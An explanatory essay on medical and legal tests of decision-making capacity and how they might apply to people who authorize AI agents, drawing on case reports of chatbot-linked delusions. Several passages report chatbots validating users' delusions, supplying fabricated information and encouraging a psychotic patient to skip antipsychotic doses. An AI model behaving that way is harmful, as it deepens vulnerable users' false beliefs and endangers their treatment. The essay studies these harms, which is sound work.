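# Decision-making capacity and the people who authorize AI to act for them

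## The four abilities that make up decision-making capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Others must respect the choice of an adult who has it, even if they think the choice is foolish, but somebody else decides for an adult who lacks it. Doctors apply the idea to patients who accept or refuse treatment, and courts to people who want to marry, manage their property or conduct a lawsuit. In the version most common in American hospitals, people have capacity if they can express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate that those facts apply to their own case, and reason about the options.

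The same question arises about people who authorize an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages, making payments or changing files, as well as answer questions. The person who authorizes it is called the principal, the usual legal term for someone who authorizes another to act. A principal also makes a decision, which is to hand over certain tasks and whatever follows from them. Medicine already has a test for whether someone can make a decision, though doctors and lawyers developed it for rather different decisions.

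### From paternalism to informed consent

Until the 1960s, doctors mostly decided for their patients and often told them little. Appel (2024), in *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making*, recounts a 1961 survey in which nearly 90 percent of American physicians often or always kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, nearly all physicians disclosed the diagnosis. Over the same period, the doctrine of informed consent became established. It requires a doctor to tell the patient what a treatment involves and obtain the patient's free agreement before starting.

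A right to decide is of little use to someone who is unconscious or has advanced dementia, so doctors needed a way to tell who could exercise it. Earlier, judges settled the question when it came up, and a person they found "incompetent" usually lost authority over nearly everything to a guardian. In 1977 the psychiatrist Loren Roth, the lawyer Alan Meisel and the sociologist Charles Lidz surveyed the tests then in use and found five, ranging from whether a patient expressed a choice to whether the patient actually understood the treatment. They compared the search for a single test to a search for the Holy Grail. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed the four-part version in 1988. Many American states have since written one or more of the four abilities into law, according to Appel's survey of state statutes, so doctors in those states cannot revise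 the list on their own.

When a patient is found to lack capacity, the decision passes to another person. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes the usual sequence in the United States. The doctor first looks for a cause that treatment might remove, such as fever or sedation. If the incapacity remains, the doctor turns to any instructions the patient left or to a surrogate the patient chose in advance. If there are neither, the doctor turns to relatives, generally the spouse first and then adult children. The surrogate may accept a treatment the patient was refusing, and the hospital may then impose it.

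Misjudging someone's capacity in either direction is a serious mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision-Making Capacity* describes the two errors as failing to protect someone who cannot decide, and denying someone who can decide the power to direct her own life. Even when a patient is correctly found to lack capacity, her present wishes still carry some weight. A person with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to weigh a treatment but still care a great deal about certain things.

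### What each ability involves

*Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 2006) traced all four abilities to American cases and statutes. Judges and legislators had used them in various combinations, often without defining them.

Expressing a choice is the least demanding of the four abilities. A patient lacks it if they cannot reach a decision or cannot communicate one. Someone with locked-in syndrome after a stroke may understand the doctor and have a firm preference but be unable to signal it, even by blinking or lifting a finger. A patient also lacks this ability if they change their mind so often that nobody can carry out any treatment, though doing so in response to new circumstances is not a sign of incapacity.

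Understanding means grasping the facts that matter to the decision. For a treatment, these are the patient's condition, the treatment's purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Doctors check understanding by asking patients to explain these facts in their own words. As an example of someone who lacked understanding, *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) quotes an English judgment about a woman who could not connect sex with pregnancy and had almost no idea how her babies came to be inside her.

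Appreciation means believing that the facts apply to oneself and seeing what they mean for one's situation. The Stanford entry gives the example of an elderly woman with dementia whose feet are gangrenous. Her surgeons want to amputate and think she may die otherwise. She can repeat all of this back to them, so her understanding is intact. But she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed, which suggests that she does not believe anything is seriously wrong with them, so her appreciation is probably impaired.

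Reasoning means weighing the options in light of the facts and one's own values. Kane and colleagues quote expert evidence about a woman who could not identify the pros and cons of a course of treatment, and who became distressed and disengaged whenever anyone asked her to weigh them. The test concerns how a person reaches a decision, not which decision they reach. Berg and colleagues even allow a patient to reason from a false premise, provided the conclusion follows from it. A patient with a delusion can therefore reason well, and if the delusion affects their capacity, it has to count as a failure of appreciation.

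Critics find the reasoning requirement the least convincing of the four. Many people know what they want but explain it badly, and Appel reports psychological evidence that people often construct their reasons only when asked. An interview may therefore measure how well people justify their choices rather than how they made them. Articulate people, for example, can give good reasons for a choice they made without reasoning.

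### When disbelief counts as a failure of appreciation

Patients disbelieve doctors for all sorts of reasons, some of them good. Grisso and Appelbaum, in their 1998 book on assessing competence, therefore set conditions that a patient's belief must meet before it shows a failure of appreciation:

1. The belief is substantially irrational or unrealistic.
2. It results from impaired cognition or affect, that is, from disordered thinking or emotion.
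3. It bears on the decision.

Requiring real irrationality before finding that someone lacks appreciation protects people who simply disagree with their doctors. In an example from Berg and colleagues, a man who rejects the diagnosis of schizophrenia still appreciates his situation well enough, because he accepts that he hears voices and wants medicine to stop them.

The requirement that an impairment cause the belief protects religion and culture. A Christian Scientist who holds that only prayer heals has a belief most doctors think false, but he did not come to it by losing touch with reality. Emotion can be the cause as easily as confusion. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, found several articles that identify appreciation as the ability depressed patients lack. In *Beyond Cognition*, Bursztajn and colleagues (1991) describe a retired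 professor of 72 with an aortic aneurysm who was refusing surgery. He could recite the risks and benefits in a deadpan way, from notes he had taken to make up for his poor memory, so a test of understanding alone would probably have found nothing wrong. He denied being depressed, though he had lost weight, energy and pleasure in things.

As for relevance to the decision, an Ohio court considered a woman with uterine cancer who refused treatment because she preferred faith healing, and who also wrongly believed that a certain evangelist was her husband. The court held that her faith in spiritual healing was separate from the delusion. She knew she was ill and would probably die without treatment, so she could refuse it. A Massachusetts court likewise upheld a woman's refusal to have a gangrenous leg amputated, because she accurately believed that she had gangrene and that it would likely kill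 her. The relevant difference between her and the woman waiting for her feet to heal is what each believed about her own body.

On the thin reading of appreciation described so far, a person has to believe the facts and see that they apply. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a person must also be able to imagine what it would be like to live through the possible future states, and bring that into the decision. Their view is attractive because someone who chooses between amputation and death without any sense of life after amputation seems to be missing something. But psychologists have repeatedly found that most people predict their own future feelings badly. If capacity required doing this well, most healthy adults would lack capacity for most serious decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that assessors have no easy way to tell when this deeper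 appreciation is present.

Even the thin reading has opponents. *Unreasonable reasons* warns against turning it into a duty to believe medical facts, because medical advice rests on the best evidence of its time and psychiatric diagnoses are often controversial. *Wish to die trying to live* (2025), on an English case about a patient known as ST, adds that values affect belief. A patient who hopes to live may weigh a bleak prognosis differently from her doctors, and if the difference comes from her values, it is no ground for overruling her. Saks (1991), in *Competency to Refuse Treatment*, would limit the inquiry to delusions as courts define them in will contests. She accepts the awkward consequence that psychiatric patients may refuse treatment because they think they are not ill. Massachusetts's highest court reached the opposite result about a man with schizophrenia, because his denial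 of the illness kept him from appreciating why he needed medication. Nobody has a clear rule for where a sincere, hopeful or stubborn belief ends and an impaired one begins, but Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions at least identify what an assessor has to show.

### The English Mental Capacity Act

England and Wales have a single statute on capacity, the Mental Capacity Act 2005. It presumes that people have capacity, so anyone who thinks a person lacks it has to establish that. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. Anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests, which includes considering their past and present wishes and encouraging them to take part in the decision.

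Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if he or she cannot do any one of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

A person has the first ability, understanding the relevant information, if they can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. That information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. This requirement is demanding for anyone who hands over authority, because nearly all the consequences come from what the other party does later.

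Under section 2 of the Act, an inability to decide counts as incapacity only if a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes it. A healthy adult who cannot follow the information therefore keeps capacity in law, a result some critics reject. The standard of proof for incapacity is the balance of probabilities.

Appreciation is missing from the list. According to Kane and colleagues, the drafters left the word out on purpose because they expected complications. Courts use the idea anyway. When Kane and colleagues coded the reasons given for capacity or incapacity in 131 published judgments, the most common was the person's ability or inability to appreciate. It made up 42 percent of the reasons tied to "understand" and 45 percent of those tied to "use or weigh". Published cases are a small and contentious subset, so these figures do not describe everyday assessments,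 but they do suggest that judges find it hard to decide capacity without asking whether the person believes the facts apply to them.

### What any acceptable test must respect

Writers on capacity largely agree on some constraints. The strongest is inclusivity, which requires any acceptable test to find most ordinary adults capable most of the time. Failing this requirement is enough to make a theory wrong, and the richer reading of appreciation fails it. Appelbaum sets the threshold so low that only patients at the very bottom of the range of performance count as incompetent. The same requirement applies when the test is used for principals of AI agents. If a proposed standard of understanding would disqualify most users, its supporters have to explain why the users, rather than the standard, are at fault.

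Capacity also depends on the decision and can change over time. A person may be able to choose a meal but not a chemotherapy regimen, or may be able to make both choices in the morning but neither after a dose of medication. General tests of mental function are therefore poor substitutes for assessing a person's ability to make a particular decision. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short set of questions on orientation, memory and arithmetic, was once an accepted test of capacity. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) found that scores below 20 out of 30 made incapacity considerably more likely, scores above 24 made it much less likely, and scores in between did not change the likelihood.

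The four abilities come in degrees, but for each decision a person is judged either to have capacity or to lack it, because a hospital needs to know who has the final say on whether an operation goes ahead. On the "sliding scale" view, the standard for having capacity should be stricter when a mistaken choice would do more harm.

Finally, value neutrality requires room for unusual choices. Doctors used to infer incapacity from a patient's refusal of treatment, and the standard safeguard is to judge only how the patient reaches a decision. The philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object to this safeguard, citing a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it helped her before and nothing else has worked. She would rather die than undergo it, and her decision fits what she now cares about most. They would ask how most reasonable people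 would judge her choice, call it irrational on that basis, and override it. Most theorists resist this approach because the same appeal to majority opinion could override a dialysis patient who wants to stop treatment.

### How often people lack capacity

Sessums and colleagues reviewed 43 prospective studies of capacity to decide about medical treatment. Capacity was lacking in 2.8 percent of healthy older controls and 26 percent of medical inpatients (confidence interval 18 to 35 percent). Clinicians were usually right when they diagnosed incapacity, but they recognized it in only 42 percent of the patients who had it.

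Rates of impaired capacity are much higher in dementia and depend heavily on severity. Appelbaum reports that more than half of people with mild-to-moderate dementia may have impaired capacity, and that everyone with more severe dementia lacks it. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, compared 30 people with early-stage Alzheimer's and 30 healthy controls on the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview that scores all four abilities. The two groups differed significantly in understanding. Capacity also depends on the decision. *The Use of Mental Capacity and Mental Health Laws* (2025), a literature review, describes an English study of 40 people with dementia, in which one could decide about treatment and around a quarter could decide about admission to hospital.

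Some of the variation comes from the assessors. Appelbaum reports that when five physicians judged patients from videotaped assessments without a common standard, their agreement was no better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). Giving physicians specific legal criteria raised the kappa to 0.46, which is still only moderate agreement.

### Technology users and the ability to carry out a decision

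*The Heart of the Matter* (Burton, Clayville and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to apply the test to technology. Its example is a fictional patient, Joe, who has early-stage dementia and an implanted defibrillator that can restart his heart. Joe asks his cardiologist to turn the device off at the next visit, then changes his mind at home. In medicine, the question is whether Joe can make this decision. If he can, a specialist carries it out and can first ask him what he meant.

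Users of technology usually have no such person between the decision and the act. They often act within a second or two of deciding, and the effects can reach much further than they had time to consider. Burton and colleagues therefore propose "decisional-executive capacity", which adds the ability to carry out one's own decision in a way that fits one's longer-term goals. Their examples and remedies are modest. Somebody who writes an email while drunk may mean every word and still defeat his own purpose. Remedies include a 15-minute delay on outgoing messages, or a warning before a message goes to the whole workplace.

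The proposal has weaknesses as an account of capacity. Burton and colleagues describe doctors as checking whether a choice is consistent with the patient's character and "reasonable" by social standards. This is hard to reconcile with value neutrality and leaves out most of what Grisso and Appelbaum measure. They also count prisoners among people who lack capacity, although a prisoner's difficulty is coercion. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests with users.

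It is right about the absence of a professional. An AI agent changes the situation again, because the user no longer carries out the decision alone. Like Joe, the user says what should happen and leaves someone or something else to do it. But Joe's cardiologist has a duty to make sure that Joe understands what he is asking for, and is trained to find out whether he does.

No known study has assessed the decision-making capacity of people who authorize AI agents. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from court judgments on related decisions and from research on what users know and what they approve.

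## People whose delusions involve the chatbot they rely on

Since 2025, psychiatrists have published case reports of patients whose delusions concerned a chatbot or grew during long conversations with one. The press calls this "AI psychosis". Most of these patients took a chatbot's advice but did not authorize it to act for them, so they were not principals of AI agents in the full sense. But they relied on a system while delusional, often about the system itself, and a person in the same state could authorize an agent.

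### A patient who knew how language models work

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who took a stimulant for ADHD and had never been psychotic. She had worked with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and reported a firm understanding of how they work. After a long stretch on call with little sleep, she began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and pressing it to "unlock" more. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

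Pierre and colleagues do not report a capacity assessment, but they describe the chat logs in enough detail to consider each of the four abilities on that night.

Her understanding was probably intact. She knew how such systems produce text, and ChatGPT's replies included accurate warnings that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She could very likely have explained these facts in her own words.

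Her appreciation failed because she came to believe that her own conversation was an exception to what she knew about chatbots in general, and that a digital persona of her brother was waiting for her. In other replies, the chatbot made this easier to believe by listing traces of his online life, describing "digital resurrection tools" as emerging, and assuring her that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something".

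Her reasoning was sound, given that belief. If a software engineer had hidden a persona for his sister to find, it would make sense for her to supply more facts about him and keep trying. Her choice was also clear and steady, since she carried on through the night.

The abilities can be distinguished this clearly only during those few hours. By the time she reached the hospital, she was agitated and disorganized, and her thoughts jumped from one subject to another, so her reasoning had probably failed too. Any assessor would have noticed a problem by then, but a quiz about how AI works would not have revealed it earlier in the night. If she had authorized an AI agent at that point to search her brother's accounts and pay for tools to rebuild him, she could have passed the quiz and still lacked the capacity to give that authority.

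### What doctors decided in an English case

Doctors did assess capacity in a case from England. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. He declined the antipsychotic doctors prescribed, olanzapine, citing the chatbot's advice. The doctors found that he lacked capacity to consent to admission because of impaired insight, and detained him under the Mental Health Act.

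His transcript shows how a chatbot can undermine appreciation without harming understanding. When he asked what mania is, the chatbot correctly told him that it usually brings a loss of insight, but then presented his asking as a sign of strength. The reply gave him a fact about the illness and a reason to think it did not apply to him.

The doctors also judged that he lacked capacity regarding his use of the chatbot, and they wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that the ban limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but defend it as proportionate, temporary and subject to review. This judgment may be the closest the medical literature comes to a finding that someone could not decide to rely on an AI system. It is a weak precedent because the report does not state what he needed to understand about chatbots or which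 of the abilities he lacked.

After his discharge, he agreed to keep the restriction. He then entered a private hospital voluntarily, where staff at first found him mildly manic with poor insight. He refused olanzapine again, and this time staff judged that he had the capacity to do so despite his poor insight.

### Delusion, mistake and unusual conviction

Many people hold false or strange beliefs about AI without being ill. A user might think that a chatbot checks every answer against a reliable source before displaying it. He is wrong, and his error matters if he is about to let the system file his taxes. But he picked up the idea from a colleague or from the confident tone of the answers, not because of an impairment. He lacks information, and the remedy is to give it to him. If the explanation fails, he still has capacity under English law, which requires an impairment for a finding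 of incapacity.

A woman might belong to a small religious group whose members believe that God guides them through AI, and she might consult a chatbot before every large decision. Most people would think she is wrong, and no technical explanation would change her mind. But she learned the belief from other people, holds it as a matter of faith, and can accurately describe what engineers think the system is. Her position is much like that of the Christian Scientist who refuses treatment, and value neutrality protects her for the same reason.

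An assessor cannot tell these people from Ms. A by what they believe. The man in the English case also described a "spiritual awakening". *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that other chatbot users without a recognized mental illness report such experiences, though these can be destabilizing.

Seeing whether a person changes their mind when corrected helps distinguish a mistake from a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard American psychiatric manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." The man with the tax return will probably change his mind when somebody shows him that a citation was invented. But this test can't distinguish delusion from faith, which also survives contrary evidence.

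To tell those two apart, the assessor has to ask how the belief began and what else changed at the time. A conviction suggests illness if it appeared within days, along with sleeplessness, racing thoughts and withdrawal from family, but not if it developed over years among other believers, in someone who otherwise lives as before. Relatives may be better witnesses than the person concerned. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that users and people close to them had sent to a support group. Loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in the reports by other people, though those cases may also have been more severe.

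A chatbot's agreement should not count as a community of believers. Other people get tired, object or compare the claim with what they know. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes chatbots as mirroring a user's language, building content around the user's ideas and validating them without testing them against reality. It is therefore useful to ask whom the person would consult to check the belief. The man in the English case asked ChatGPT whether its answers were correct, and it replied that they were correct for his situation. When he later gave the same prompt to a different model, it suggested seeing a doctor.

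Finally, the belief counts against a person's capacity only if it affects the decision. Someone who thinks her chatbot is conscious may still be able to authorize it to sort invoices, provided she would withdraw the permission if it sorted them badly. If she would never withdraw it, because she believes the chatbot has chosen her, then the belief is affecting her decision.

Even clinicians find these judgments difficult to make from written reports. When pairs of them coded the 185 reports, they agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (a kappa of 0.52). The reports were short and retrospective, and judgments based on an interview should be more reliable.

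### How common these patterns are

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is the largest study of actual conversations. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest, from none to severe, for "reality distortion potential", their potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

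The model rated 0.076 percent of conversations severe, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 conversations rated severe daily. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about one in 2,100, the model detected signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

Both figures count conversations, and one person in a long episode may have many, so neither is a rate of delusion. Fabricated facts can receive a severe rating with no delusion involved, which raises the first figure. The second figure is probably too low because people who act on a false belief often never tell the chatbot. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 percent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. The results cover only one company's product.

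Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, the ones with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs received a higher share of approving ratings than average. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that their decision-making is intact.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study of hospital records from 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The study found AI psychosis rare overall. Patients in a first episode of psychosis made up 61 percent of the cases, according to Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*. Nobody has yet had reason to assess these people. In Denmark, psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the records of roughly 54,000 patients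 with mental illness (a figure from Futurism) and identified 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions had worsened in eleven of them, according to PsyPost. The search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about a chatbot, so the true number is likely higher.

The 185 reports to the support group cannot show how common these delusions are, because people sent them to report harm, but they do indicate what the delusions are about. Raters found delusions in 102 reports, and the most common theme, in 47 of them, was that the AI was conscious.

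### Whether the chatbot causes the delusion

A chatbot might cause a delusion, worsen an existing one, or merely be in use while one develops. Delusions have long incorporated new technologies, such as radio and television. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, some will become psychotic while using one. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure includes cases regardless of cause.

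The case reports do not establish that chatbots caused the delusions. Ms. A had lost sleep and was taking a stimulant. When she relapsed three months later, her new delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin think drugs are the more likely cause in the case they reported.

The evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions is stronger. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already psychotic when he began spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot validated his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic.

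Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same influence in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. The model fitted the data far better when it included influence in both directions than when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but the chatbot's effect on users faded more slowly. The most persistent effect was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones, which kept a delusional theme going over long stretches.

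This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, but not that they cause them. Something outside the conversation, such as worsening insomnia, could cause both. The sample also consists of people who had already come to harm, many of them from a support group. An experiment that deliberately exposed people to delusional replies would give stronger evidence, but Mehta and colleagues rightly call it unethical. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on conversation histories from 18 such users and found that they still produce the behaviors typical of these episodes.

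The cause of the delusion hardly matters to the finding of incapacity itself. Ms. A's belief would prevent her from meeting the appreciation requirement for capacity whether sleeplessness, medication or ChatGPT had caused it.

The delusion's origin matters more for what should happen next. If the chatbot feeds the delusion, a break from it is one of the practicable steps that may restore the person's ability to decide, and an assessor should try it before reaching a lasting conclusion. The 19-year-old agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for brief supervised tasks. He also accepted monthly injections, partly so that he would not have to decide about medication every day. His delusions weakened over about three months. The injections may explain most of the improvement, since his stability closely followed them. If a chatbot only accompanies the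 illness, removing it will not restore the patient's ability to decide and may deprive him of something he values.

Capacity law would have the most difficulty with the possibility that a chatbot can produce a fixed false belief in a healthy person. Augustin and colleagues suggest that previously healthy users may be vulnerable because of ordinary weaknesses, such as confirmation bias and susceptibility to social influence. Nearly everyone has these, so treating them as impairments would violate inclusivity. Until such a user develops a disorder that a psychiatrist can identify, he keeps the legal power to authorize whatever the chatbot has persuaded him to want. Any protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the law on deception and undue influence or the way companies build the product.

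## Alzheimer's patients who could choose a proxy, and an AI offered as one

Some people who can no longer make a medical decision can still choose who should make it for them. Doctors and lawyers generally set a lower standard for this capacity to appoint than for the capacity to decide. A person who authorizes an AI agent also chooses what will handle later decisions. If the lower standard applied to that choice, people could validly authorize an agent while understanding little about the decisions it would make.

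### People who could appoint but not consent

The main evidence comes from research on who can take part in clinical trials. Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Preservation of the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Decision Maker*, interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's disease about two hypothetical trials, a lower-risk drug trial and a higher-risk brain surgery trial. They also asked each person about appointing a research proxy to decide for them whether to join a study. They used a standard competence interview for the trials and designed their own for the appointment. Five psychiatrists separately watched all the interviews, and the majority view determined whether a person had each capacity.

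Fewer than half of the 188 patients could consent to the drug trial, and fewer than one in five could consent to the surgery trial. The Hospitalist's *Have the conversation early*, a report of a talk by the psychiatrist Scott Kim, gives the figures as 82 and 31. Kim's lecture slides, *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, give 75 out of 181 for the drug trial. The most likely explanation for the difference is that seven people had no recorded judgment of their capacity and the magazine counted them as capable.

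The two accounts agree about the people who could not consent. Of the 106 who could not consent to the drug trial, 40 (38 percent) could still appoint a proxy. Of the 157 who could not consent to the surgery trial, 86 (55 percent) could. The second share is probably higher because many people with milder impairment also could not consent to the riskier surgery trial. The other 66 of the 106 could neither consent to the drug trial nor choose someone to decide about it, so the ability to appoint a proxy could not be taken for granted.

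Unreliable judgments probably don't explain the whole gap, though the psychiatrists did often disagree. They were unanimous about the drug trial in only 45 percent of cases, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from slight (a kappa of 0.17) to substantial (0.64). In an earlier exercise, 52 psychiatrists watched a recorded interview with one man with Alzheimer's, and 31 thought he could consent while 21 thought he could not. But Kim's breakdown shows that only 21 of the 106 people were judged unable to consent by a three-to-two vote. Even if all 21 were among the 40 who could appoint a proxy, that leaves 19 people whom at least four psychiatrists considered unable to consent and a majority considered able to appoint. Judgments about appointing presumably varied too, so the exact percentages are less certain than the existence of the gap.

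Kim and Appelbaum had proposed criteria for this capacity in 2006. According to Appel, in *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy*, a person had to be able to do three things:

- understand the key issues about the nature of research, after a full explanation, and apply them to themselves
- say whether they would appoint a proxy, and name one
- explain why they chose that person

These criteria draw on the same abilities as the ordinary test, but applied to different material. Someone who appoints a proxy has to know what research is and that it might involve them, but doesn't have to compare the risks and benefits of any particular trial.

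### Why appointing can be easier than deciding

A person deciding whether to join a surgery trial must understand unfamiliar facts, such as the chance of bleeding in the brain, remember them, and weigh them against a benefit that may never come. A woman who names her daughter as proxy relies on things she has known for decades. Because Alzheimer's usually damages recent memory first, she may forget the explanation of the trial within minutes and still know which of her children she trusts.

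Her reason for choosing a proxy can also be short. "She has always looked after me and she knows I hate hospitals" is a complete explanation, and the psychiatrist can check it with the family. An equally short reason for joining a trial, such as "I want to help", doesn't show whether she understands what the trial might do to her.

According to The Hospitalist, Kim believes that people's core values often survive after memory and thinking have begun to decline. His slides offer some support from a 2002 comparison of 34 people with Alzheimer's and 14 healthy people. Just over a fifth of each group would have volunteered for a study involving brain surgery, and slightly more than half of each group for a brain-imaging study. But all of the healthy people would have joined a drug trial, compared with only 65 percent of those with Alzheimer's. The similar percentages prove little in groups this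 small, but they fit the idea that someone who can't give valid consent may still have recognizable preferences, including about who should speak for them.

Leniency also has a practical justification. If a patient who has lost the capacity to decide is not allowed to appoint someone, the decision goes to a relative whom the law selects, to a court, or to nobody in particular. An assessor who sets the bar too high therefore takes away her choice of who decides for her.

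Giving instructions in advance is harder than naming someone to decide. HIGN's clinical guidance, *Decision Making in Older Adults with Dementia*, notes that a patient with advanced dementia may still be able to appoint a health care proxy even if they cannot complete a living will. A living will records which treatments the patient would accept or refuse, so the patient has to imagine situations that have not happened and decide what they would want in each. Kim and Appelbaum likewise thought that giving written instructions about future research required a higher standard of capacity than naming a proxy.

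### How low the standard should be

No American jurisdiction applies the same standard to appointing a health care agent as to making medical decisions. Appel found that every jurisdiction that addresses the question favors a lower standard for appointing an agent, though they disagree on how much lower. Some states borrow from contract law. Michigan, for example, requires the person to be of sound mind and to act voluntarily, free of duress, fraud and undue influence. Legislators in Vermont and Utah wrote rules specifically for appointing a proxy. Among clinicians, Moye and colleagues (2013) were the first to propose a test for ordinary medical settings, and Navin and colleagues later proposed a less demanding one.

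| Standard | What the person has to show |
|---|---|
| Moye and colleagues | Understands what it means to give someone else authority over health care decisions, in view of present or future incapacity; can settle on an appropriate proxy and express that choice consistently |
| Navin and colleagues | Expresses a consistent choice of agent; has a basic understanding of what an agent does |
| Vermont | Has a basic understanding of what it means for another individual to make these decisions, and of who would be appropriate; can identify whom they want |
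| Utah | No fixed list of abilities; the assessor considers whether the person has wanted the same agent over time, whether the choice fits past relationships or has a good justification, and whether the person expressed it when at their best |
| New York | Nothing, unless a court has found the person incompetent or appointed a guardian |

The standards differ most in how closely an assessor looks at the person chosen. If a patient consistently named a man she met last week, an assessor would have no ground for objecting under Navin and colleagues' test, but the choice would immediately raise questions under Utah's rules. Moye and colleagues, in a passage reproduced in Spectrum Institute's *Capacity to Name a Health Care Proxy*, also restrict who counts as appropriate to someone who has a social rather than professional relationship with the patient, knows the patient's values and is willing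 to serve. They advise clinicians to ask further questions if the proposed agent has failed in such duties before, or if the patient switches agents around the time the candidates visit.

New York's rule spares sick people an examination they might fail on a bad day. Spectrum Institute quotes a New York legal center's advice that a person with dementia needs only a "moment of clarity". But the rule offers little protection from a relative who brings a form to the bedside, until somebody goes to court. Utah's approach seems to protect better against this, because a long-standing preference is hard to fake and does not depend on how well the patient performs in an interview.

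Appel thinks all of these tests neglect what the appointment would change. He sorts cases into four categories, and recommends more scrutiny and more certainty from each to the next:

1. The proposed proxy is the person who would decide by default anyway.
2. The patient has never appointed anyone, and wants someone other than the default decision-maker.
3. The patient wants to replace an earlier proxy after an event that explains the change, such as a divorce or a death.
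4. The patient wants to replace an earlier proxy, and no such event has occurred.

He reasons that a mistake does more damage to the patient's own wishes when there is evidence that she once wanted someone else. If a woman names the husband who would have decided for her anyway, little can go wrong. If she dismisses the sister she carefully chose five years ago, either the dismissal or the original choice misrepresents her. The scheme is sensible, but it is hard on a patient who has come to see her sister more clearly, because people often lose trust in someone without any event that an outsider could point to.

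### What the donor had to understand in Re K, Re F

English law reached a similar position through property. *Re K, Re F* (1988) concerned enduring powers of attorney, documents by which one person, the donor, let another manage their affairs even after the donor lost capacity. Both donors had signed while mental disorder already prevented them from managing their own property. It seemed odd that someone could hand over a power they were unable to exercise. Mr Justice Hoffmann nevertheless held the documents valid, because the donors had understood the nature and effect of what they signed. He listed what that involved:

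- that the attorney would be able to assume complete authority over the donor's affairs, if those were the terms
- that the attorney would in general be able to do anything with the donor's property that the donor could have done, again if those were the terms
- that the authority would continue if the donor was or became mentally incapable
- that in that event the donor could not revoke the power without confirmation by the court

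A donor could meet every item on this list without knowing how to run an estate or manage investments. But she had to understand how far the authority reached, how long it lasted and how hard it would be to take back. In that respect, the English list requires more than Navin and colleagues' standard of a basic understanding of what an agent does.

Enduring powers of attorney also had safeguards beyond the donor's understanding. An attorney who believed the donor was becoming incapable had to apply to register the power with the court, and relatives received notice and could object. Lasting powers of attorney replaced enduring powers in 2007, under the Mental Capacity Act, so a donor must now understand the foreseeable consequences, including what the attorney might do.

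### Fifteen people who trained an AI to speak for them

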